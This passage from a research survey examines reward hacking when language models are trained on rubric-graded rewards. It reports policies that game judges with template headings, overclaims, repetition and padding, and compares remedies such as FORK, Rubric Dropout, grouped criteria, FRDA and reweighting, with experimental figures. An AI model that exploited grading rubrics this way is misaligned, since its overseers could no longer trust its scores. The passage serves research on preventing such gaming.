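A strong model that tried to exploit the rubrics succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 such tasks, depending on which model had written the rubrics. Giving the writers explicit safety guidance didn't close the gap. The rates also depend heavily on the checker. For one writer's rubrics on 45 especially hard tasks, the rate for the same answers was 33.3%, 66.7% or 75.6%, depending on which of three versions of the checker was used. Rubrics based on a prepared list of permitted and prohibited claims were never exploited on those 45 tasks, but this result is partly due to the test's design, because the checker used the same list.

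### Adding criteria of a different kind

One remedy for rubrics that don't penalise unwanted content is to add criteria that do. *AdvancedIF* (2025) did this for instruction following. When the researchers removed these criteria, the policy went back to producing overlong responses and stray text that misled the judge. The paper reports this qualitatively, without measuring the effect.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested a more thorough remedy, their own reward FORK, with the same policy model and rubric collection as Mahmoud and colleagues. FORK checks every sentence of the response to calculate precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. It combines precision with the usual weighted share of criteria met, in such a way that a high value for one can't make up for a very low value for the other. One comparison run instead added two general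 criteria to every rubric, for necessity and factual correctness, and another gave more weight to the existing absence criteria.

With the ordinary rubric reward, the medical policy's responses beat the untrained model's only 10.6% of the time. With FORK, they won 68.0% of the time, met about as many criteria and were much shorter. FORK also did better overall than the runs with added or reweighted criteria. The judge that compared the responses had the same instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues gave their judges without the rubric. Those instructions favour concise, accurate answers, which FORK trains for directly, so part of the gain is unsurprising. However, the preference held when Ryu and colleagues changed the instructions.

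FORK discourages repetition in the response. It divides one unit of credit per criterion among the sentences that address it, so if two sentences both say to take the child to hospital, each gets half. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold. Repetition in the rubric raises a sentence's credit, because a sentence that addresses two near-duplicate criteria gets credit from both. The sentence will then look more necessary than it is, unless the judge raises the threshold.

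A fixed list of penalties can miss habits that develop during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a model examine 32 recent responses every five training steps and write at most one new penalty for a behaviour that the reward seemed to encourage. Each penalty that a response triggered lowered its score by 0.5 points. Without penalties, about 60% of a counselling policy's replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story by a creative-writing policy contained the word "galactic". Late in training, the policies trained with penalties scored higher on separate benchmarks, with 3.84 against 3.39 for counselling and 60.8 against 56.0 for writing.

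Baldo and colleagues reject a new penalty if an existing one covers the same behaviour, because a duplicate would punish it twice. They kept the list free of overlap and still reduced gaming. But they added the penalties to a reward model trained on human preferences, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about rubrics.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. An attacking model writes a response that earns full marks but contains a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. A repairing model then revises the rubric until the response loses marks. In their example, a rubric that checks only for the capital of France gives full marks to a response that places Paris in Asia, so the repair adds a check on the city's location. The process runs for up to seven rounds, and in each one the criteria must test distinct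 requirements so that no feature of a response earns credit twice.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, up from 70.1% for the originals. When the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing a response, accuracy was 71.7%. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement came from what the criteria tested rather than how many there were.

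Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics, often by small margins. They kept their lead when the benchmarks controlled for length and style, which hints at less gaming but doesn't measure it directly. The experiment shows that a short rubric can become harder to exploit without redundancy, but because no version allowed criteria to overlap, it doesn't show whether varied checks of the same requirements would have strengthened the rubric further.

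## What happens when overlapping criteria are dropped together?

Yang and colleagues' *Rubric Dropout*, the source of the die and nursemaid's elbow rubrics, comes closest to testing overlap directly. The method keeps each rubric as written but ignores a random part of it at every training step. One version picks the criteria to ignore one at a time, so a near-duplicate of an ignored criterion usually still counts. The other ignores similar criteria as a group. If near-duplicates help a shortcut survive, ignoring them as a group should produce better policies. It mostly did, but the differences were smaller than the gap between two runs of the same method.

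### Training without dropout

Yang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the model answered 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, and both the training judge and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers. The physician-written criteria for these prompts never appeared in training, so the test could reveal gaps in the training rubrics as well as the training judge's errors.

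At first, both judges' scores rose. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points.

A policy trained on science rubrics declined more steeply. Its reference score on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then its responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the maximum length, so the fall can't be due only to a quirk of the reference judge.

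### How dropout works

Rubric Dropout changes only the reward calculation. For each prompt, it randomly leaves out a fraction f of the criteria, always keeping at least three. The judge still marks all 16 responses on the whole rubric, so dropout requires no extra judging, but the reward counts only the verdicts on the remaining criteria. All 16 responses share the same selection, or mask, because GRPO couldn't sensibly compare scores based on different criteria. Rubric Dropout draws a new mask at every step, and evaluation always uses the full rubric.

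In the battery example, response A curtly sends the child to hospital, B is informative but advises waiting at home, C meets all five criteria, and D meets only the two least important. The table gives their rewards when the program masks, or leaves out, two of the criteria.

| Criteria left out | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 and 5 (warning signs, plain language) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
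| 1 and 3 (go to hospital, burn risk) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

One mask favours A over B, and the other gives B full marks. Over many masks, these effects cancel. To show this, Yang and colleagues take the advantage before GRPO divides it by the standard deviation, which for response i is

u_i = Σ w_k δ_ki

where δ_ki is the verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict on it. If the program leaves out each criterion independently with probability f, the masked advantage has

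mean = (1 − f) u_i

variance = f(1 − f) Σ w_k² δ_ki²

The mean shrinks by the same factor for every response, and GRPO's division removes that factor, so the only remaining effect is noise. The noise is greatest when a response's lead depends on a single heavy criterion. If a response leads by 2 points because of one criterion with a weight of 4 and a δ of 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at f = 0.5. If the same lead comes from four criteria with a weight of 1 each, the standard deviation is 0.5.

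Yang and colleagues suggest that noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows general improvement, though they offer this only as an intuition. One reason to doubt this is that each training step covers many prompts, each with its own mask. An opening summary that always satisfies "well-organized" is still rewarded on about half of the prompts at every step, so much of the noise should average out.

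Alternatively, the noise may keep the policy from settling on one template. Late in training, the science policy's word choices were more varied with dropout, with an average entropy of 0.347 compared with 0.295 without it.

### How much dropout helped

The table shows the average reference score between steps 400 and 600, when gaming was well under way. The medical policies answered prompts from HealthBench-Hard, and the science policies answered 368 ResearchQA prompts that weren't in the training data.

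| Policy size (parameters) | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Overclaims also became less common in every setting. For the largest science policy, they fell from 37.3% of criteria to 29.5% with 50% dropout.

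Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The largest science policy lost 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 without it, so about three-quarters of the decline remained. The peaks hardly changed. In medicine, the largest policy peaked at 31.5% with 50% dropout and 31.2% without it. A developer who could regularly check the policy with a reference judge might therefore do about as well without dropout by stopping training at the peak.

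Slower learning doesn't fully explain the gains from dropout. The largest policies earned nearly the same reward on the full training rubrics with and without it. When Yang and colleagues compared medical policies at points where each had an overclaim rate of 40%, the reference score was 31.3% with dropout and 28.5% without it. The advantage persisted when they extended training to two passes through the data.

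At step 600, the training judge marked about 87% of the criteria as met with or without 50% dropout, but the reference judge marked 52.3% as met with dropout and 48.7% without it. Dropout helped most on criteria that required attention to the user's context, where the share met rose from 31.3% to 44.0%. It seems to have preserved some of the content that is hardest to fake.

To find the best dropout rate, Yang and colleagues trained the largest medical policy at five rates. It scored 28.2% without dropout, 28.7% with 20% dropout, 29.2% with 30%, 28.5% with 40% and 30.1% with 50%. They recommend 30–50%, but the dip at 40% suggests that differences of a point or less mean little.

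At 60% dropout, the score fell to 27.7%, below the baseline. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the remaining criteria no longer covering everything that matters. The noise formula can't explain the drop, because f(1 − f) is 0.24 at both 40% and 60% dropout. The policy earned less undeserved credit than the baseline, with overclaims at 37.8% against 40.4%, but its answers were slightly worse. That pattern fits a loss of coverage, though a single run could also produce it by chance.

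### An outside test

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, used dropout as a baseline for their method of balancing dimensions of quality. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a different training judge, GPT-4.1 mini. Both 30% and 50% dropout beat the ordinary rubric reward on all four benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 points late in training.

On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, accuracy averaged 45.0% with 50% dropout and 40.7% without dropout, so a judge's preferences can't explain the gain. But dropout also helped on ResearchQA, where the run without dropout barely declined, from a peak of 80.0 to a late average of 79.6. With 30% dropout, the late average was 81.8. Dropout may therefore improve training in general, as well as limiting gaming. Xia and colleagues reported no repeated runs and didn't test dropping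 similar criteria together.

### Reweighting instead of dropping

Dropout spreads the training pressure across criteria, while *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its method, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria that currently separate one response from another and less to criteria that all responses meet or all fail. POW3R beat ordinary rubric rewards in 24 of 30 comparisons, which measured rubric scores and how often a response met every required criterion. It also reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

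When Yang and colleagues trained the largest medical policy with POW3R, its late reference score was lower than with fixed weights (27.0% against 28.2%) and its overclaim rate was higher (42.2% against 40.4%). They suggest that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

Overlap would make that worse. Suppose half the responses to a prompt use a shortcut that satisfies five near-duplicate criteria. The verdicts on all five then vary as much as possible between responses, so all five gain weight together.

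Yang and colleagues used a simplified version of POW3R, so the comparison isn't a full test of the method. Their version didn't balance categories of criteria, because RubricHub has no category labels, and it didn't smooth the weights over time. The comparison also measured performance on new prompts with different criteria, where a method that learns the training rubric faster could easily do worse.

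### Why copies weaken dropout

If a requirement appears r times in a rubric and the program drops each copy independently with probability f, the probability that it drops all of them is f^r. With three copies and 50% dropout, that is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If the program instead keeps or drops the three copies as a block, the probability of losing the requirement is 50%.

In practice, the program leaves out a set number of criteria rather than making a separate random choice about each. If it leaves out exactly m of K, the probability that all r copies go is

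C(K − r, m − r) / C(K, m)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The table shows that this makes copies slightly harder to remove.

| Copies | 30% dropout, independent | 50% dropout, independent | Exactly 8 of 16 criteria | 50% dropout, as a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 9% | 25% | 23% | 50% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12.5% | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 3.8% | 50% |

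These probabilities can overstate the problem. With three copies and 50% dropout, half of the requirement's weight survives on average whether the program drops the copies separately or together. Copies only make the reward steadier. If r copies share one criterion's weight and always receive the same verdict, dropping them separately reduces the noise variance to 1/r of a single criterion's, while dropping them together restores the full variance.

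In the noise formula, a shortcut that satisfies many criteria therefore looks the same as a broad improvement. If dropout works by making narrow gains noisy, it will do little against a shortcut that satisfies every criterion in a group of near-duplicates.

Dropping copies as a block also has the same effect as merging them into one criterion with their combined weight, then dropping that criterion. Block Dropout therefore simulates a minimal rubric, at least when the blocks contain true copies, while independent dropout leaves the redundancy in place. This makes comparing the two relevant to redundancy, even though every run uses the same rubrics. The comparison applies only to training with dropout, because in an ordinary additive reward, replacing exact copies with one criterion of the same total weight changes nothing.

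### How well the blocks catch overlap

Yang and colleagues build the blocks before training by linking criteria with similar wording, as they did for the elbow rubric. Links can form chains, so two criteria may share a block because each resembles a third. To stop blocks from growing too large, the program breaks up any that contain more than 40% of the rubric's criteria (or more than three criteria, if that is higher). As a result, the criteria that repeat a requirement most often may not be dropped together. In a rubric with 16 criteria, seven restatements of one requirement would exceed the limit, and the program would drop them independently.

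During training, the program drops whole blocks in random order until it has removed about half of the rubric's weight. It keeps any block whose removal would leave fewer than three criteria.

Many blocks contain more than restatements. In the elbow rubric, one block combines the condition's medical names with the main age range, and another contains four criteria about anatomy. If the mask removes those two blocks, the reward no longer checks the main age range, which is what the user asked about.

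Yang and colleagues define leakage as a measure of how much of a dropped signal survives. For each criterion the mask leaves out, they find its highest verdict correlation (φ) with any remaining criterion, then average these values. They applied independent and block masks to saved responses from the largest science policies, using eight evaluation prompts with 16 responses each. Across all coupled pairs of criteria, leakage was 77% with independent masks and 40% with block masks.

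They also calculated leakage for only the criteria whose verdicts varied between responses, and it fell from 41% to 7%. The 7% is closer to a best case, because they built the blocks for this calculation from the verdicts themselves, while the blocks in training came from text similarity.

Some leakage would appear even if the criteria didn't overlap, because taking the highest of several correlations picks up chance agreement. With 16 responses and four unrelated remaining criteria, leakage would average roughly 25%.

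The effective dropout rate measures how far a mask changes the differences between responses:

f_eff = 1 − ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the masked reward and the full reward across a group of responses. If criteria were uncorrelated and contributed equally, dropping 50% of them would remove 50% of the variance in reward. Independent dropout removed only 20%, which means a random half of the rubric scored responses much as the whole rubric did (ρ is about 0.89).

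Near-duplicates could be the reason, but so could real differences in quality. Those differences could produce an average correlation of 0.27 between criteria, which would have the same effect in a rubric of eight criteria, about the length of those in ResearchQA.

Yang and colleagues estimate an effective rate of about 30% for block masks. They calculated this as f × (1 − leakage), or 0.5 × 0.6, rather than measuring it. The same calculation gives about 12% for independent masks, compared with a measured 20%, so the block figure is only a rough guide.

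### Blocks against independent dropout

Training runs that dropped overlapping criteria together in blocks had a better reference score late in training and fewer overclaims than runs using the other method, in all six comparisons. Both methods used a dropout rate of about 50%.

| Policy size (parameters) and subject | Change in reference score with blocks (points) | Change in overclaims (points) |
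|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, science | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| 4 billion, science | +1.8 | −2.4 |
| 1.7 billion, science | +2.2 | −2.7 |
| 8 billion, medical | +0.8 | −2.7 |
| 4 billion, medical | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| 1.7 billion, medical | +1.9 | −3.4 |

Five of the six comparisons use a single run of each method. Yang and colleagues trained only the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with each method. The table uses the later pair of runs, in which blocks scored 25.9% and independent dropout scored 23.1%. In the earlier pair, independent dropout did better, scoring 26.2% against 25.1% for blocks. Averaged over both pairs, blocks lead by less than a percentage point.

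The two runs of independent dropout differ by 3.1 points, which is more than any difference in reference score between the methods in the table. This makes the largest medical gain over training without dropout, 3.0 points, doubtful. It comes from the earlier run, which scored 26.2% against a baseline of 23.2%, while the later run scored 23.1%.

Still, all six comparisons favour blocks, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times if blocks made no difference. With the earlier medical pair included, six of seven favour them, and a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about once in 16 times. This evidence is suggestive, but a few repeated runs could easily overturn it.

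Even if the advantage is real, it may come from added noise rather than from removing near-duplicates, because dropping criteria in blocks removes more variance at the same nominal rate. Yang and colleagues argue that the extra noise can't fully explain the gains.

The closest comparison among their runs is independent dropout at 60%. If every pair of verdicts in an eight-criterion rubric has a correlation of 0.27, that rate would remove about 27% of the variance, close to the estimate for blocks. The largest medical policy scored 27.7% with independent dropout and about 30.9% with block dropout at 50%. More noise alone apparently doesn't guarantee better answers, although this comparison also relies on single runs and an effective rate estimated from science prompts.

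### What the copies protect

Redundancy protects sound requirements as well as shortcuts. Suppose the battery rubric has three near-duplicates of "tells the parent to go to an emergency department now". With independent dropout at 50%, at least one remains 87.5% of the time, so the reward nearly always gives some credit for sending the child to hospital. Block Dropout removes all three together half of the time. The instruction then earns nothing, and a response that recommends waiting at home can win.

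Whether copies help or harm therefore depends on what satisfies them. If the judge recognises the instruction reliably, copies keep an important requirement in force. If an empty phrase satisfies all three copies, they preserve the reward for that shortcut. Yang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, giving each criterion its own dropout rate, with a rate of zero for those that must always count. This would protect an essential requirement without copying it, but it would also always reward any shortcut that satisfies the protected criterion.

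None of these runs compares a minimal rubric with a redundant one under an ordinary reward. Near-duplicate criteria mostly change how much weight each requirement carries, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested reweighting under an additive reward. Over three seeds, medical policies trained with a reweighted rubric averaged 25.3 on held-out physician criteria, compared with 26.0 with the original weights and 54.1 before training. Reweighting didn't prevent the decline, but the experiment didn't test overlap itself.

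Varied checks might combine better with dropout than near-duplicates do. Suppose three varied checks test whether the response sends the child to hospital, and a shortcut fools the judge on only one of them. With independent dropout at 50%, the shortcut earns credit half the time, while a response that gives the instruction earns some credit 87.5% of the time. The program should therefore drop near-duplicates together but varied checks separately. Nobody has tested this, and text similarity would be a poor way to distinguish near-duplicates from varied checks. For example, "Gives the parent no reason to wait at home" could easily end up in the same block as the instruction to go to hospital.

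## Does the rule for combining verdicts decide whether overlap helps?

Dropout changes which criteria count at each training step, but the reward is still the sum of the remaining verdicts. Verdicts can be combined in other ways, and the choice of rule largely determines what effect a redundant criterion has. Four restatements of one requirement can nearly triple the reward for a shortcut under one rule and leave it unchanged under another.

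### What copies cost under a sum

Suppose a rubric has seven equally weighted items, including "well organised", and the policy has a template of headings and bullet points that always satisfies that item. The template earns 1/7 of the reward, or 14%. If the rubric instead states the item in four ways, it has ten items, and the same template earns 4/10, or 40%.

The effect on training is larger still, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses. Suppose that half the responses in a group use the template, that half meet each of the other six items, and that all these verdicts are unrelated. In the seven-item rubric, the template accounts for 1/7 of the variance in reward. In the ten-item rubric, four verdicts always match, so their sum has 4² = 16 times the variance of a single item. The other six items together contribute 6 times that variance, so the template accounts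 for 16/22, or 73%, of the total. Using the template raises a response's advantage by about 1.71 instead of 0.76. Meeting any other item raises it by about 0.43 instead of 0.76, so the copies also weaken the incentive to meet the other items.

If the four items share the weight of the original one, the template earns 1/7 again, as it did in the minimal rubric. So when verdicts are summed, copies do no harm if the designer notices them and splits the weight, but they don't reduce the template's reward either.

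### Requiring every check to pass

Varied checks are a better test of what the rule can do. Suppose three differently worded checks cover whether a response says to take the child who swallowed the battery to hospital. On each check, the judge wrongly passes a response that fakes this instruction 30% of the time and wrongly fails a sound response, which gives the instruction, 5% of the time. The table shows the average share of the requirement's weight that each response earns. In the last column, the judge's wrongful failures are independent.

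| Rule | Fake, independent errors | Fake, coinciding errors | Sound response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| At least two of three | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| All three | 0.027 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

When the verdicts are summed, varied checks don't lower the average reward for faking, but a fake usually gets part of the weight instead of all or nothing. Conjunctive aggregation, which gives the reward only if all three checks pass, cuts the average reward for faking by a factor of eleven if the judge's errors are independent. If one trick fools the judge on all three checks, requiring all three to pass doesn't reduce the reward.

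Real checks probably fall in between. If the judge makes one decision for all three checks 40% of the time and three separate decisions otherwise, its errors have a correlation of 0.4, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured between different judges. A fake then passes all three checks with probability 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.027, or 14%. This is about half the average reward under a sum, but five times the 2.7% expected if the checks were independent.

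Requiring every check to pass makes sound responses fail more often. If each check wrongly fails a sound response 5% of the time, 14% of sound responses lose the whole weight with three checks, and about 79% would with thirty. That error rate isn't pessimistic. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical test, misses made up 3.2% of all verdicts even for the strong training judge, and 6.8% for the weak one. Requiring only two of the three checks to pass would fail fewer sound responses, but it blocks far fewer fakes.

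Conjunction also gives a fake more influence on the policy in the rare cases where it succeeds. If all 16 responses in a GRPO group fake the instruction, at least one passes all three independent checks in about 35% of groups. When exactly one does, its advantage is +3.9, compared with about +2.6 for a fake that passes all three checks under a sum. So a trick that works on every check takes longer to find, but training then reinforces it strongly.

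A conjunctive group usually contains different requirements rather than three checks of the same requirement. The choice of groups then matters a great deal, as the battery rubric shows. As before, response A curtly sends the child to hospital, while response B is informative but advises waiting. Each group below carries the combined weight of its items.

| Groups that must hold together | A | B | C | D |
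|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Hospital and vomiting; the other three | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hospital and burn risk; the other three | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |

The second row groups the two instructions about what to do together, which breaks the tie in favour of A. The third row's grouping requires the hospital instruction to come with an explanation of the danger. A omits the explanation, so it earns nothing and loses to the response that keeps the child at home.

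### Grouping criteria in training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests grouping on real rubrics using ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 medical criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a consultation, such as recognising an emergency and planning tests. It rewrites the criteria in each dimension as a short description and adds a failure clause. This is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the dimension whatever else the response contains. The judge returns one verdict per dimension, and the reward is their weighted sum.

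The paper derives what this does to the incentive. Under a sum, raising the probability p_i of meeting criterion i raises the expected reward at a fixed rate, w_i / Σ w. If criterion i belongs to group k, with combined weight W_k, and the verdicts are independent, the rate becomes

(W_k / Σ W) × (the product of p_j over the other criteria in the group)

Meeting a criterion therefore adds much reward only when the response is likely to meet the rest of its group. With seven equal criteria that the policy meets half the time each, meeting one adds on average 7 × 0.5⁶, or 11%, of the reward it would add under a sum. If the policy meets each 90% of the time, meeting one adds 3.7 times as much as under a sum. This removes most of the reward for isolated, easy points, but also for a first step towards meeting a hard group.

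Near-duplicates are mostly unaffected by this multiplication, because a response that meets one copy meets the others too, but they still add to the group's weight. In the paper's example, a user reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the original rubric has 32 criteria. The dimension for possible causes inherits a weight of 118 out of 233, while the one for emergency care inherits 59. Listing causes therefore counts twice as much as sending the user for urgent evaluation, only because more points in the original list concerned causes.

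To compare ways of combining verdicts, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts, with three seeds for each reward. They scored each trained policy on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The appropriateness score uses criteria that physicians agreed on, which cover whether the response gets the decision right for the user. The other score uses criteria specific to each prompt, which resemble the training rubrics more closely.

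| Reward | Appropriateness | Score on prompt-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, reweighted, duplicates set to zero | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
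| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The cleanest comparison is between the sum and the word-for-word groups, because both rewards use the same criteria. Grouping raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, and the worst grouped run (31.9) scored higher than the best additive run (28.4). Halving the maximum response length left the additive policy at 27.1, so shorter responses don't explain the gain.

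Of these experiments, the reweighted run comes closest to removing duplicates under a sum. It gave zero weight to formatting criteria and to the 11.3% of criteria that the researchers had tagged as duplicates. It also tripled the weight of critical criteria and penalised needless tests, so it can't isolate the effect of overlap. But if duplicates had caused most of the decline, removing them should have improved appropriateness, and it didn't improve at all.

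Strict conjunction wasn't necessary either. The partial-credit version, which scored each dimension from 0 to 3, did about as well as the pass-or-fail version. So did a reward where the judge read the original list and gave one score from 1 to 10. In all three, no criterion earns points on its own. That probably makes copies less harmful, since a judge who gives one overall score doesn't add a point for each restatement, although repetition could still draw the judge's attention to a requirement.

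Merging everything into a single pass/fail dimension caused a different problem. In about two-thirds of the groups, every response received the same reward, which gave GRPO no learning signal. The policy maintained its appropriateness but improved less on the prompt-specific criteria.

An audit before training helps explain the results. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how much each reward changed on a 100-point scale.

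| Edit | Sum | Grouped word for word | One score for the list | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Only the sum gives substantial credit for naming things. Grouping removes that credit, and the failure clauses penalise a needless test, which no criterion in the original list did. Yet deleting the most important advice lowers the score only slightly under any of these rewards. In the grouped versions, this may be because many answers already failed the group that contained the advice, so deleting it could not reduce their credit for that group.

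None of the trained policies in the table recovered the untrained model's appropriateness. This is partly because ProRubric still adds up its dimensions, so extra material can raise the score. Responses from the ProRubric policy averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 11,700 for the policy trained on the sum and 3,000 before training. When the researchers retrained both policies and checked them every 50 steps, the additive one fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first check and ended at 23.8. The ProRubric policy was still at 50.3 at the first check but ended at 35.3.

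A second reference judge from another company also ranked all the grouped and whole-list rewards above the sum, but it placed the word-for-word groups (22.4) above ProRubric (20.3). The advantage over a sum therefore looks more secure than the ranking of the alternatives. That advantage was larger in medicine than elsewhere. On science questions, grouping the original criteria recovered only 2.6 points in the run reported, while ProRubric, which rewrites them, recovered an average of 7.5 over three seeds. In creative and practical writing, even the sum improved appropriateness by 16.0 points over the untrained model.

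In another run, the researchers added one missing, heavily weighted criterion to each list: the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With summed verdicts, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as regrouping the entire rubric did. Some gain is unsurprising, because the added criterion is almost the same as the physicians' criteria. Combining it with ProRubric gave 43.1, which suggests that better coverage and better aggregation fix partly different problems.

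These experiments show that the combining rule matters when the criteria stay the same, but they don't vary how much the criteria overlap. Most of ProRubric's groups combine different requirements from one stage of a consultation, so the gains come mainly from limiting trade-offs between requirements. Nobody has yet trained a policy on several varied checks of the same requirement under both a sum and a conjunction, which would be necessary to test the example with the three hospital checks.

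### Balancing dimensions

Copies gain influence under a sum because they add weight to their subject. A rule that fixes each subject's influence in advance takes that advantage away. Xia and colleagues propose such a rule, which they call Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA). A language model assigns every criterion to one of a few dimensions, which for everyday chat are instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. FRDA then calculates the reward in three steps:

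1. For each dimension d that the rubric covers, calculate the weighted share of its criteria that response i meets, r_id.
2. Subtract the group's mean for that dimension and divide by its standard deviation, (r_id − μ_d) / σ_d.
3. Average the results over the dimensions with equal weight, and normalise the average again within the group.

A dimension with twenty criteria now affects the update no more than a dimension with two. If "well organised" is the only style item in a rubric that covers three dimensions, style makes up a third of the average whether the rubric states the item once or four times. This protects against copies, but it gives the item far more weight than the 1/7 it had in the minimal seven-item rubric. Copies can also still dominate within their dimension. If the only other style item is "concise", stating "well organised" four times gives it 80% of the style score.

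When Xia and colleagues averaged the dimensions without dividing by the standard deviation, the policy's late score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, fell to 64.8, below the 67.4 of the plain reward. They attribute this to dimensions with widely spread scores, which dominate a simple average. Copied criteria widen that spread. Suppose responses meet each criterion half the time. If a dimension has ten criteria that correlate at 0.1, its score has a standard deviation of about 0.22, because the verdicts partly cancel. If the ten criteria are copies, the standard deviation is 0.5, the same as for a single criterion, so the dimension would have more than twice the influence on the average.

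The table shows the average score between training steps 400 and 600 for a 4-billion-parameter policy. The dropout column gives the better of two versions of Rubric Dropout, one that leaves out 30% of criteria and one that leaves out 50%.

| Benchmark | Plain reward | Dropout | FRDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
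| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

FRDA gained 1.9 to 9.0 points over the plain reward, with the largest gain on GPQA Diamond, which has known answers. It also clearly beat dropout on three benchmarks and roughly matched it in medicine, where the training rubrics spread their weight most evenly across dimensions. This fits Xia and colleagues' explanation that FRDA corrects imbalance, but one benchmark in one balanced subject is weak evidence.

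Total reward on the training rubrics rose at about the same speed with and without FRDA, so the method didn't simply slow learning. Chat responses were shorter with FRDA, averaging 4,496 instead of 5,180 at step 600. But each result comes from one training run, and the experiment didn't separate duplicate criteria from other reasons for a dimension having many criteria.

Equal weighting also ignores the designer's view of which dimensions matter most. Suppose the battery rubric has three dimensions: what to do (items 1 and 2), explanation (items 3 and 4) and plain language (item 5). Under a plain sum, A and B both have an advantage of zero. Under FRDA, B's advantage is +0.52 and A's is −1.15, worse than the −0.73 for response D, which gives no useful instruction. A answers the urgent question but loses on two of the three dimensions. A fixed weight for each dimension would avoid this while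 still limiting the effect of copies, but Xia and colleagues didn't test that.

### Discounting criteria that agree

Other methods keep the sum but reduce the weight of criteria whose verdicts agree. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* does this as the last step of Recursive Rubric Decomposition, after splitting broad criteria and filtering out redundant ones. It starts from a bound on how often a weighted rubric prefers the worse of two responses:

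probability of error ≤ exp(−(w·μ)² / (2 wᵀΣw))

Here w contains the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion favours the better response on average, and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the criteria's errors. If all the criteria are equally good and their errors are equally correlated, the exponent grows with the effective number of independent criteria, calculated as for an ensemble of judges. Adding copies of a criterion therefore barely lowers the bound.

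Designers could calculate the best weights if they knew μ, but finding μ requires knowing which responses are better. The method therefore uses weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where 1 is a list of ones. This approach, called whitening, transforms the verdicts so that they no longer correlate and then weights the transformed verdicts equally.

Whitening removes only part of the extra weight that copies get. If r criteria agree perfectly and are unrelated to the rest, each gets 1/√r of a normal weight, so together they get √r times the normal weight. The four statements of "well organised" would count twice instead of four times. The table compares this with other weighting rules, again assuming that the other six items are unrelated and that all verdicts vary equally.

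| Weighting rule | Share of weight, stated once | Share of weight, stated four times |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 14% | 40% |
| Weights that fall with each correlation (MatrixReward) | 14% | 31% |
| Whitened weights | 14% | 25% |
| Copies share one weight | 14% | 14% |

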